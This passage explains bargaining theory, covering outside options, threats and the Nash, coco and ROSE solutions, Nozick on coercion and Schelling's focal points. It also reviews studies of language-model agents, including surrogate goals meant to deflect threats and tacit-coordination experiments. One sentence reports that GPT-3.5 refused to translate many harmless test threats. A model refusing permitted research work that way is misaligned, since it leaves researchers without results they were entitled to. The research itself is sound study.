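The outside option principle depends on the bargaining procedure, because it assumes that a party must hear a counteroffer before leaving. Wickelgren thinks this is realistic when people meet in person, since you can always shout one last offer as the other person walks away. On the telephone, a seller can name a final price and hang up. Binmore and colleagues report that Shaked found several equilibria in this case, because the buyer may or may not believe that the price is final.

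A similar difficulty arises when a seller can move between two buyers. Suppose the house is worth 20 to one buyer and 13 to the other, and everyone is very patient. By the outside option principle, the seller should get 13 from the buyer who values it at 20. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, show that any price from 10 to 20 can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that the sale may be delayed or the house may go to the buyer who values it less. They recover the principle by restricting behaviour. For example, a failed negotiation with a buyer must not make a later sale to that buyer much more likely, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping that the talks will fail.

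Having an exit can hurt the person who has it. In *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, Watson studies the case where only one party can leave but both receive something if it does. Suppose that A can leave for a job worth 6, and that B could then farm both plots and earn 13. Together they would earn 20 by cooperating. Each is equally likely to make the next offer, and each round of delay reduces the value of their earnings by a tenth. In one equilibrium, they get 10 each, as though A could not leave. In another, both expect A to leave as soon as either rejects an offer. B then concedes little, because B would earn 13 if A left, and A averages only 6.5. A would leave after a rejection because 6.5 in the next round is worth only 5.85 today, less than the 6 from the job.

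An outside option can also hurt the party who has it when the other side has private information. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, buyers who place a low value on a good show this by responding slowly. That is harder to do when the seller can sell on the open market instead. Buyers who value the good highly then can't always accept at once, and the seller is worse off.

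When the parties can affect each other's incomes during the talks, their inside options may not lead to a single predicted outcome. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* studies bargaining in which each party's income in a round without a deal depends on how both act in that round. Some of these games still have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement, but others have many when the parties are patient, including some with long delays that benefit nobody. A fence that keeps each neighbour's sheep out of the other's crops while they talk would remove this problem.

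## What happens to the default when one side can make threats?

When the two neighbours bargain from 6 and 4, each expects the other to farm peacefully if the talks fail. Suppose A announces before the talks that it will drive cattle through B's field if they reach no agreement. The raid would destroy the 4 that B can earn alone and reduce A's own earnings by 1. This is a variable threat, a harmful action that a party chooses to move the disagreement point in its favour and commits to taking if talks fail.

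### Nash's two stages

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cases where threats matter. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe Nash's method for parties who can pay each other. Each party declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two declarations fix the disagreement point. The parties then choose whatever gives them the largest total and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

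If A declares the raid and B can only farm, the disagreement point moves from (6, 4) to (5, 0). Working together still yields 20, so the surplus is 15 and each gets 7.5 of it. A ends up with 12.5 and B with 7.5, compared with 11 and 9 before, so A gains 1.5 from the threat without carrying it out.

Without the threat, A's share was (20 + dA − dB)/2. A threat that would do harm h to B at a cost of c to A lowers dB by h and dA by c, so it raises A's share by

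(h − c)/2

and lowers B's share by the same amount. Threatening therefore pays whenever the action would hurt the other party more than the party that takes it.

B may have a threat of its own. If B could ruin A's crop of 6 at a loss of 2 to itself, both would declare raids and the disagreement point would be (−1, −2). The deal would then give A 10.5 and B 9.5. These terms are close to the original 11 and 9, but a breakdown would now leave the neighbours with a combined loss of 3 instead of the 10 they would have earned by farming peacefully.

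Once talks have failed, A would rather keep its 6 than give up 1 to ruin B, so in Rubinstein's model B would ignore the threat. Nash's method needs parties who can bind themselves, and players in his cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues explain in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, a party that can reduce both sides' payoffs to zero gets 3 out of a total of 6, but it would get only 1 if the other party could treat the threat as empty. If it would also lose 1 by carrying out the threat, its share falls to 2.5.

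Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who threatens to stab himself on a householder's porch unless he gets $10. The stabbing would hurt him (c) far more than the householder (h), so (h − c)/2 is negative and a calm man should gain nothing from the threat. He has a better chance of getting the money if he looks too disturbed to consider how badly he would be hurt.

### Paying people not to hurt you

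Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same deals with a different method. Their coco value first gives each party half of the largest total the two can achieve together. To adjust for strength, Kalai and Kalai then imagine a contest in which each party cares only about its lead over the other, and they move half of the resulting lead from the weaker party to the stronger. A gets half of the total of 20 plus half of the lead of 5, which is again 12.5.

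Their main example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. One seller earns $1 on each hot dog and the other earns $2, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Together they earn the most, $240, when the $2 seller takes the beach and the $1 seller takes the airport. An equal split would give each $120. If each tried only to outdo the other, both would go to the beach, where the $2 seller would earn $100 and the $1 seller $50. Half of that $50 difference is added to the $2 seller's equal share and subtracted from the other's, so they should end up with $145 and $95. To get there, the $2 seller makes $200 at the beach and pays the other $55.

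Both sellers would go to the beach anyway without a deal, so neither is threatening to do anything unusual. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, accepts the result but objects that the same rule rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Under this rule, if you acquire a weapon that costs you nothing to use and that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, I owe you $500 for not using it, and I would owe you more if the weapon were more harmful.

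Kalai and Kalai prove that only the coco value meets a set of six conditions. Diffractor rejects one of them, which says that a party can never lose by having more actions to choose from. For example, in the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel gives you more actions, but your opponent can then demand that you swerve some of the time.

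Kalai and Kalai illustrate the purpose of the condition with two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get nothing. They can agree that one will water and the other will pay 2, which leaves each with 3. But if a neighbour with a broken sprinkler could expect the full 5, because the other would still water to get 1, both neighbours would want to break their own sprinklers first.

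### A fallback that each party would choose

Diffractor objects that A would make such a threat only because it expects B to give in. If the talks failed, A would wish it had declared something else. Diffractor therefore suggests that the parties use a correlated equilibrium, where neither would want to deviate alone, as the default and split the surplus over it equally. A earns 6 by farming and 5 by raiding, so it would farm, and the deal returns to 11 and 9.

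An ordinary Nash equilibrium would also remove A's threat. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria partly because they are much easier to compute, and partly because parties who can coordinate on a deal can presumably also coordinate on a fallback.

Many games have a great number of correlated equilibria, and Diffractor offers no principled way to choose one as the fallback. The two drivers at a crossroads, for example, could fall back on a traffic light or on a habit in which the same driver always goes. Either way, their combined payoff is as large as possible, so there is no surplus left to divide and the choice of fallback determines what each driver gets. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what to assume about everyone outside a given group, who might be fighting each other or forming groups of their own.

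This kind of fallback protects B only from threats that A would rather not carry out. Suppose A could steal B's harvest, leaving A with 8 and B with nothing. Stealing it would then be A's best action if bargaining broke down, and an equal split of the surplus would give A 14 and B 6.

In a comment on Diffractor's post, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defended the harsh fallback. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the policy that does best overall and keep to it, even when an action it requires looks bad at the time. If declaring a raid gets A 12.5, A does better as an agent that really would raid. Demski also pointed out that parties can gain by changing their preferences before the talks if an equilibrium sets the fallback. For example, an A that had learned to enjoy raiding would raid in equilibrium. Demski did not think this second argument was very strong,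 because the coco value probably doesn't reward honesty about preferences either.

How well the harsh policy works depends on B's policy. If B refuses to deal with anyone who has declared a raid, A gets 5 instead of the 11 it would get from peaceful bargaining. If B gives in, A gets 12.5, so B must give in at least four times out of five for the threat to do as well as bargaining peacefully. But B can choose its policy too, and if B is known for refusing, A has a reason not to threaten it. Demski's argument therefore supports committing to resist threats as much as committing to make them.

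An audience can change this calculation. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong considers an extorter with twenty targets, such as a gang that sells "protection" to shops. If one shopkeeper resists, the gang burns down that shop, and the other shopkeepers see that the threat is real. With the neighbours' figures, an extorter facing twenty people like B would lose 6 on the one who resisted and gain 28.5 from the other nineteen.

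### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. For two parties who can pay each other, it is the average outcome of two imaginary negotiations, one where A moves first and one where B does.

The party that moves first commits to an action. It then pays the other party just enough to respond in whatever way makes their total largest, instead of in the way that is best for the other party alone. For any given action, the first mover can therefore keep

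(largest total) − (other party's best payoff)

and it picks the action that makes this as large as possible. The other party gets whatever remains of the largest total that the two could achieve by any combination of actions. If T is that total, and SA and SB are what A and B can keep by moving first, then A's ROSE value is

(T + SA − SB)/2

Suppose the neighbours work together only if both name the same division of the 20. If A moves first, it can keep 16 and leave B with 4, the amount B could earn alone. If B moves first, it can keep 14. A's ROSE value is (20 + 16 − 14)/2 = 11, the same as when they bargain from peaceful farming.

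Suppose A now has a device that can destroy 4 of B's wealth at no cost to A, whatever B does. If A uses it, B's best payoff without a deal falls from 4 to 0. But the total they can reach together also falls, from 20 to 16, so A can still keep only 16. Diffractor proved that adding devices of this kind never changes the ROSE value, however much they can destroy and however many parties have them. For the simple case in which one party acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor also proved that no other rule meets a set of five conditions that includes this resistance to threats.

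In that simple case, the acting party gets the most it could have earned by pursuing only its own interest. If only one neighbour has a working sprinkler, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both sprinklers work, each neighbour gets 3. Under the ROSE value, a neighbour can therefore gain by breaking their own sprinkler, which brings back the incentive Kalai and Kalai wanted to avoid.

Diffractor admits a further weakness. The device in the proof does its damage whatever B does, but A originally threatened to send in the cattle only if B refused. Under that threat, B's best payoff without a deal falls to 0 while the total stays at 20, so A can keep all 20 by moving first. A's ROSE value rises to (20 + 20 − 14)/2 = 13, and B's falls to 7. This is slightly worse for B than Nash's method, because the ROSE calculation leaves out the 1 that A would lose in the raid.

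The ROSE value does limit how much a party can gain from a threat. If A could do harm of 1,000 instead of 4 at the same cost, Nash's method would give A 510.5, and B would have to pay 490.5 from its savings. The ROSE values would still be 13 and 7.

### Banning the threat

If the parties must instead respect boundaries, A may not drive cattle into B's field without B's consent, so A may not declare that as its fallback. The disagreement point therefore stays at (6, 4) however much harm A could do. The table gives A's share and then B's under each approach.

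| How the parties set the fallback | A can ruin B's crop at a cost of 1 | A can steal B's crop and end up with 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's threats, or the coco value | 12.5 and 7.5 | 14 and 6 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 11 and 9 | 14 and 6 |
| ROSE value | 13 and 7 | 14 and 6 |
| Boundary rule | 11 and 9 | 11 and 9 |

Only the boundary rule protects B from profitable theft. It also requires more of A, which would have to settle for 6 after a breakdown when it could take 8. A correlated equilibrium never requires a party to act against its own interest in this way. The boundary rule therefore needs support from outside the calculation, which Critch's three tests check for.

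The rule also permits some threats, because a party can do harm without leaving its own land. Suppose one neighbour owns the lawn and the other enjoys looking at it, and watering it is worth 1 to the owner and 5 to the neighbour, as before. The owner could leave the gardener an irrevocable instruction to water only if the neighbour pays 4. The neighbour would do better to pay, so the owner would end up with 5 and the neighbour with 1, without anyone crossing a boundary.

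Kalai and Kalai accept that their answer of 3 each may be wrong here, because it may seem unfair to charge a neighbour for watering your own lawn. The payoffs are the same as for the shared lawn with one working sprinkler, and only the ownership of the lawn differs. This supports Critch's view that a table of payoffs leaves out something people use to judge a bargain. But here people would be using ownership to limit what an owner may demand, which a ban on crossing boundaries does not do.

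### Threat or offer?

"Pay me 1 and I will keep my cattle off your field" is a threat if the neighbours would otherwise farm in peace, but an offer if they would otherwise be trampling each other's crops. Anyone who wants to ban threats therefore has to decide what to count as the outcome without the proposal.

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed distinguishing threats from offers by comparing what someone says they will do with the normal and expected course of events. A threat would make the other person worse off than this baseline, and an offer would make them better off. "Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morality requires, and these can differ. In one of his cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with an ordinary day this is an offer, but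 Nozick counts it as a threat because the owner should not be beating anyone.

In another case, a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict says he will now sell them only if the addict beats someone up. Morality does not require the dealer to sell drugs, but Nozick still counts this as a threat because the dealer is withholding what he normally provides. He suggests that when the normal course of events differs from the morally required one, we should use whichever the person receiving the proposal would prefer.

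On this view, A's demand is a threat even if A has raided B every year. But suppose A has let B graze sheep on its pasture for years without charge and now asks for rent. B would prefer the old arrangement, so under Nozick's suggestion the request for rent is also a threat, although A is only deciding who may use its own land.

Brinkmanship, which means risking a breakdown that would hurt both sides in order to get better terms, can look much like extortion. Armstrong also argues that the two have different default points because of how an outside audience reacts. Other theorists use conflict itself as the starting point. Esteban, in *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*, derives the agreement from how open conflict between the parties would end. On that approach, B has to give A something in return for A's promise to keep its cattle at home.

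A simpler test is whether someone would cross a boundary without consent. We can apply it without knowing how often A has raided before or what morality requires of farmers. A proposal to send cattle into B's field without consent would be a threat even after years of raids, while a proposal to rent A's pasture would be an offer.

The test works only if people already agree that crossing a boundary without consent is not part of the default, and agree which boundaries count. Suppose B had always drawn water from a spring until A fenced it off last year. A now says B must pay or go without. A would not cross any present boundary by keeping B out, but B is worse off than before the fence went up. Critch's definition covers a fence whether or not its builder had any right to the land, so we can't use it to choose between this year's boundaries and last year's as the starting point. Existing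 boundaries supply the baseline for neighbours who accept them, but neighbours who dispute them need some other way to choose one.

Information raises a similar problem. Armstrong's examples of extortion include a blackmailer with embarrassing photographs. If the blackmailer took them from a public street, it is unclear whether publishing them would cross any of the victim's boundaries, yet most people would call the demand for money a threat.

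### Giving the threat a harmless target

Another approach leaves the threatener as much bargaining power as before and tries to make the threatened action harmless. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) consider Bob, who has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what he really values. For example, the agent might care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements.

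Alice can now threaten to burn the money, and she has the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

In the farming example, B's agent would respond to A burning 1 of its own money as it would to the loss of B's crop. A would still get 12.5 out of the 20, because the agent would concede as much as before. But if the talks broke down, B would keep its 4. A surrogate goal therefore protects B if the talks fail but does not improve its terms if they succeed. Since A loses nothing, it has less reason to object than it would to a boundary rule, which would leave it with 1.5 less.

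Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a directory listing. In a second version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money, and a third contains a pointless threat. They sampled each model 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. They wanted each model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

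They compared four methods:

- a single prompt explaining the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation in a fresh conversation;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The fresh conversation matters because a model might be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless.

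The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, which matter because an agent that spent Bob's money to stop strangers from burning banknotes would represent him poorly. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and a little over 5 for the single prompt when models could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, the single prompt changed them by more than 10 points.

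These results come from models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, which are much weaker than current ones. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write instructions that produced more varied and sensible behaviour before they could test anything. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

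The scenarios were also simple, in that the model could only give in or refuse, and every ordinary threat had an obvious money-burning equivalent. In practice, Bob might answer hostile advertisements with his own campaign, and it is unclear what response to burnt money would match that.

Alice must also believe that the agent really cares about her burning money. Even then, if it cares equally about both outcomes, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to the threat of advertisements. But if Alice then failed to notice the surrogate goal, she would be more likely to carry out that harmful threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

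## Why do people who cannot talk settle on visible lines?

If the two neighbours cannot communicate, they can neither threaten each other nor propose a deal, but they may still have to divide the unfenced meadow between their plots. Schelling called this tacit bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he argued that a conspicuous line, such as a river or an old frontier, can decide the outcome whether or not it is fair.

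### Two commanders and a river

In one of Schelling's informal experiments, each person commanded one of two opposing forces on a map. Each wanted as much land as possible but also to avoid a battle, and had to send troops to a line without knowing where the other's troops would go. The armies would fight if the areas they occupied overlapped or had a wide gap between them.

Fourteen people on each side drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of them across sides would have prevented a battle. The river therefore worked far better than anything else on the map, but even so, only about four in ten of all possible pairs from opposite sides would have avoided a battle.

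Schelling thought that the side with the worse land accepts the river as the boundary because it has no way to suggest anything else. Suppose A and B are dividing a meadow worth 10 without talking. An old ditch would give A 6 and B 4, a row of trees would give A 4 and B 6, and both get nothing if they choose different lines. If B expects A to choose the ditch, B gets 4 by choosing it too and nothing by choosing the trees.

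If neither line stood out, the neighbours would have to guess. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each chooses its own favourite 60 per cent of the time. They agree on a line 48 per cent of the time and each get 2.4 on average. So even B, who gets less than A from the ditch, is better off with it than with no obvious line.

Schelling believed that conspicuous lines also influence people who can talk. In most negotiations, each party would accept somewhat worse terms rather than lose the deal, and the other party knows it. A negotiator who drops from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but one who drops to 49 will seem likely to keep conceding. Similarly, troops who retreat to a river can expect the enemy to think they will make a stand there.

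### What makes a line easy to agree on

A focal point works better when it is the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to find a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one. A road might have divided the commanders' land less arbitrarily than the river, but their map had several roads and only one river.

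A line is also easier to keep to if crossing it is a matter of yes or no. Schelling's example is the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was a clear rule, whereas under a rule allowing some gas, each side would have had to guess how much the other thought was allowed, where and against whom. Similarly, soldiers on the far bank of a river have clearly crossed it, but if they were a mile past an unmarked point on a plain, they could say they had misread the map.

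Each party must also know that the other is aware of the line. If A measures the meadow fairly but hides the marking pegs in long grass, the pegs are no use. A fence or a river is visible from both sides, and each party can see that the other can see it too. This brings them close to the common knowledge that made the Eiffel Tower a focal point during the blackout.

People need less shared culture to recognize a physical line than to recognize most other focal points. You have to know something about Paris to think of the Eiffel Tower, but two strangers with no common language can both notice a river. Still, Schelling stressed that what stands out depends on who is looking. Ordinary people lost in a circular area might meet at its centre, but only people trained in mathematics would look for each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Strangers who notice the same river must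 also both see it as a place to stop, rather than as a water supply that one side should secure by holding both banks. This is a problem for Critch's suggestion that even alien civilizations might converge on respect for boundaries.

### Matching for a reward

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) turned Schelling's puzzles into a controlled experiment. Some participants picked any answer they liked to a question, while others had an incentive to match the answer of a partner they could not talk to. Comparing the two groups separates answers that people happen to share from answers they choose because they expect others to choose them.

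*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design for 301 people in the United States, who answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a flower. Two randomly chosen people gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time when they simply picked one, and 31 per cent of the time when a match could earn them a dollar. This is a large improvement for questions with so many possible answers, but more than two-thirds of the pairs still failed to match.

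Players in these games do not care which answer they agree on. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, studied a situation closer to a property dispute. Their participants bargained silently over valuable objects laid out on a grid, each proposing which ones to take. Two proposals were compatible only if no object appeared in both. Some objects lay nearer to one player, but this did not affect their value. These spatial cues were powerful focal points, and pairs wasted less when they had them.

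The laboratory game most like dividing a meadow at a ditch is one in which each player can take whatever lies on their own side. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) again found that players were significantly more likely to claim near objects than far ones. They attribute this to team reasoning, in which each player asks what the two of them should do together, rather than what to do based on a guess about the other's choice. But some players whom the layout favoured did not take the advantage.

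### When each side wants a different line

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, gave people options with conspicuous labels and varied what the options paid. In one game, players imagined that their partner was a University of Chicago student, and each chose which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. When the payoffs were equal, people often coordinated on the conspicuously labeled option. When one player earned very slightly more from one option and the other player from the other, the labels lost much of their effect.

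According to Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, differences of about 2 per cent were enough to push coordination in these games below chance. To see how people could do worse than by tossing coins, suppose that each of two players chooses their own favourite with probability p. They match only if one of them insists and the other gives way, which happens with probability

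2p(1 − p)

The chance of coordinating is one-half when p is 0.5, but only 0.42 when p is 0.7 or 0.3, because two people fail to coordinate if they both give way, just as they do if they both hold out. Crawford and colleagues suggest that their results might be explained by a "level-k" account, in which people expect others to think one step less far than they do. If you expect your partner to go for the option that pays them more, you give way, and if your partner reasons like you, you both lose.

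This result is a problem for the idea that boundaries settle disputes. A and B most need an obvious line when they prefer different lines, which is when Crawford and colleagues found labels least effective.

In a similar game, Schelling's results were better, though he had few participants. If both players chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both chose tails, A got $2 and B got $3. Of the 22 people in each role, 16 of the As and 15 of the Bs chose heads. If we pair them at random, they match about 58 per cent of the time, and the As average $1.66 and the Bs $1.25. Players in either role would average $1.25 if everyone tossed coins, so almost all the benefit of the focal point went to the As, whom it favoured.

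People choosing between two options also lose fairly little by ignoring a focal point, because a random guess succeeds half the time. Schelling's commanders could draw their line anywhere, so those who ignored the river almost always ended up in a battle. Isoni and colleagues think the conclusion that cues only break ties is too extreme, and their earlier experiment with objects on a grid supports this view.

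In a 2019 experiment, Isoni and colleagues told each player only what that player stood to gain. Players failed to ignore this information, although it could not help them coordinate. Even with the other player's payoffs hidden, the cues had only small effects on how often players coordinated.

Inequality alone seems to disrupt coordination less than a conflict over which option to choose. If the ditch and the trees would both give A 7 and B 3, the division is unequal, but A and B have no reason to disagree about which line to use. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, designed a game to separate inequality from conflict and found that unequal payoffs did not stop people from using labels to coordinate. An unequal boundary may therefore work well as a focal point if the party with the smaller share has no better line to hope for.

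### Old frontiers as new borders

States that divide territory can talk, but they often settle on a line that already exists. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, examined the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. They found that these borders generally followed earlier administrative frontiers, such as provincial boundaries, rather than divisions between nationalities or easily defended lines. Borders that followed earlier frontiers also led to fewer later disputes, and those disputes were less likely to become military confrontations.

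Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier solves two problems. In the short term, it gives negotiators a line to settle on. In the long term, it helps people on both sides coordinate, because they already know which officials and courts are theirs. Only the first is Schelling's argument. An old frontier could keep the peace because it disrupts daily life less than a new one would, even if it was not especially obvious to the negotiators.

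It is also hard to tell whether the choice of line caused the peace, because states do not choose borders at random. Two provinces that separate amicably may keep the boundary between them, while a ceasefire line runs wherever the armies stopped. Later fighting across the ceasefire line might occur only because the two states were already enemies. An old frontier may also follow a mountain range that would discourage an attack even if it had never been a boundary.

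Old lines can also start disputes. Abramson and Carter (2016), in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, mapped historical boundaries from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the start of the French Revolution and compared them with territorial claims made after the Congress of Vienna in 1815. They found that competing historical borders made claims more likely. One possible reason is that the land was valuable. They also found support for a second reason, that an old boundary keeps affecting how people coordinate long after it has moved, which gives leaders an incentive to claim land along it.

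The paper's appendix reports very similar results whether the comparison is between squares on a map or between pairs of states, so the finding does not depend on how the data are divided. This does not rule out that rulers kept moving borders in places worth fighting over, and that the same places later attracted claims for the same reasons.

Carter (2017), in *History as a double-edged sword*, considers why leaders find old boundaries attractive as new borders even though such boundaries are associated with later disputes. One of his explanations is that a precedent makes a claim easy to justify. If a region has only one old frontier, that frontier is an obvious place for a border. But any precedent can justify a claim, so in a region with three old frontiers, each neighbour can justify a different border.

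### More than one obvious answer

Chile and Argentina disagreed over which of two natural lines was their border. Their treaty of 1881 put it along the highest peaks of the Andes that divide the waters. In Patagonia, however, some rivers rise east of the highest peaks and cut through the mountains to the Pacific, so the watershed there lies east of the peaks. Both lines were visible and in the treaty. Argentina claimed the peaks and Chile claimed the watershed, each preferring the line that gave it more land. They could not agree, and in 1902 British arbitration set a compromise border.

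An equal split can also be a focal point, even if no visible line marks it. When Schelling asked people to divide $100 without communicating, 36 out of 40 claimed exactly $50. A and B might likewise think of taking half the meadow each. An equal split would compete with the ditch, but it is not completely clear either, because half the acres may not be half the value.

Extra information can change which division is obvious. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax of $25. Twelve of the 16 participants divided it in proportion to income, so that the poorer person paid $10 and the richer one $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people in both positions chose an equal split. A division according to need could also fail to be obvious, because people who agree that need should count may still weigh the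 facts differently and reach different answers.

Present possession is simpler, because both parties can see who has what. Schelling tested something like it by giving one player a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Each could change their own sheet. If exactly one sheet had an X at the end, its holder got $3 and the other player got $2. Leaving both sheets unchanged therefore favoured the player who started with the X. Of the 22 players who started with an X, 18 left their sheet unchanged, as did 14 of the 19 with blank sheets. Obviousness may not be the only reason people defer to possession. Deference could also be a convention that evolved, and people often feel entitled to what they have earned.

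The first person to arrive is usually also the present possessor, until somebody else takes over what they were using. When A fenced off the spring that B had always drawn from, A became the possessor, but B had been there first. Knowing who came first also requires memory or records, and strangers may have neither.

Boundaries exist at several scales, so more than one can be a plausible stopping place. Schelling thought the thirty-eighth parallel and the narrow "waist" of the Korean peninsula were both strong candidates, and a river marked most of Korea's northern border. An army that crossed one line could still stop at the next, which might limit a war, but the enemy had to guess which line it would choose.

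The same thing happens in peacetime. B's field lies inside a village, and the village lies inside a country. If the village wants to build a road across the field, B can appeal to the fence, and the villagers can tell outsiders that what happens inside the village is their own business. Both are asking others to respect a boundary. Critch's examples of boundaries range from cell membranes to national borders, so people who follow the rule "keep to your own side" still have to decide which boundary to use when two conflict.

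### Do language models choose the same focal points?

Ballestero and colleagues also put their 12 questions to 16 large language models in November 2025. The models received no money, but their instructions described a reward for matching or for differing. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

| | Only picking | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
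| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Models match well partly because they give similar answers anyway, but they also adjust to the task. They chose 1 about 6 per cent of the time when they were only picking a positive number, and 79 per cent of the time when the task was to match. Telling a model that its partner was a person had little effect on how often its answers matched one another, but this comparison did not test whether they would match a person's.

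*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with the recorded choices of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but sometimes on different answers. When asked to match a partner by choosing one of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly picked Saturday night, while the models were split between two answers. Prompting the models to answer as someone from Nottingham fixed this.

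The same prompt did not help with a list of four American states and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida. Models tended to choose whichever place came first, but when advised to choose the option most unlike the others, they chose Ontario. In the matching task, they then agreed with each other about 57 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as people did, but a model that chose Ontario would not match a person who chose Florida. More reasoning did not help either. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then often chose the first item in a shuffled list.

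Aharon and colleagues also tested a bargaining game in which two players each assign discs on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The researchers paired two OpenAI models' choices with choices students had made in an earlier study. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, did about as well as simply giving every disc to the nearer player. With no special instructions, it earned about 28.5 points on average and the human side earned 32. With the smaller model, the human side earned 19. In this game at least, a model and people can divide things by nearness without talking.

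Language models do worse when their interests conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that they are surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Bach or Stravinsky, a game where two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones. A and B have the same difficulty with the ditch and the trees.

People who cannot talk can fail to coordinate even when their interests are identical. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can pay 5 to let Bob see the animal, or signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. If Bob always guesses, the free signal is better than paying only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that he will read it as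 she intends.

Bob cannot tell from the game whether "on" means cat or dog. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro treated it as usually meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural reading. Different models playing together scored well below the 5 guaranteed by the safe option. When Hayler and colleagues added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently took that option.

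Another of their games had two focal points, a lever that paid 1.01 and a lever with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Each rule is sensible, but two agents that follow different rules will not match. Newer models are not always better at this kind of problem. In the game with the animals, GPT-5.6 Sol took the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

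*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with models that write a strategy as computer code and improve it by playing against themselves. These agents achieved the best results so far on two tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In the card game Hanabi, agents given a written description of human players' conventions cooperated better with a bot called Will-Hanabi than earlier systems did. Partners who share written conventions no longer need to find a focal point, but the conventions must be agreed on beforehand.

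## Can respect for ownership arise without law or agreement?

In Schelling's experiment with the sheets of paper, most players left the X with whoever already had it. Many animals behave similarly. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) lists species from sea urchins to mammals in which the animal that reached a place first tends to win contests over it. Animals have no courts or contracts, so biologists have looked for reasons why each animal might benefit from respecting what another holds.

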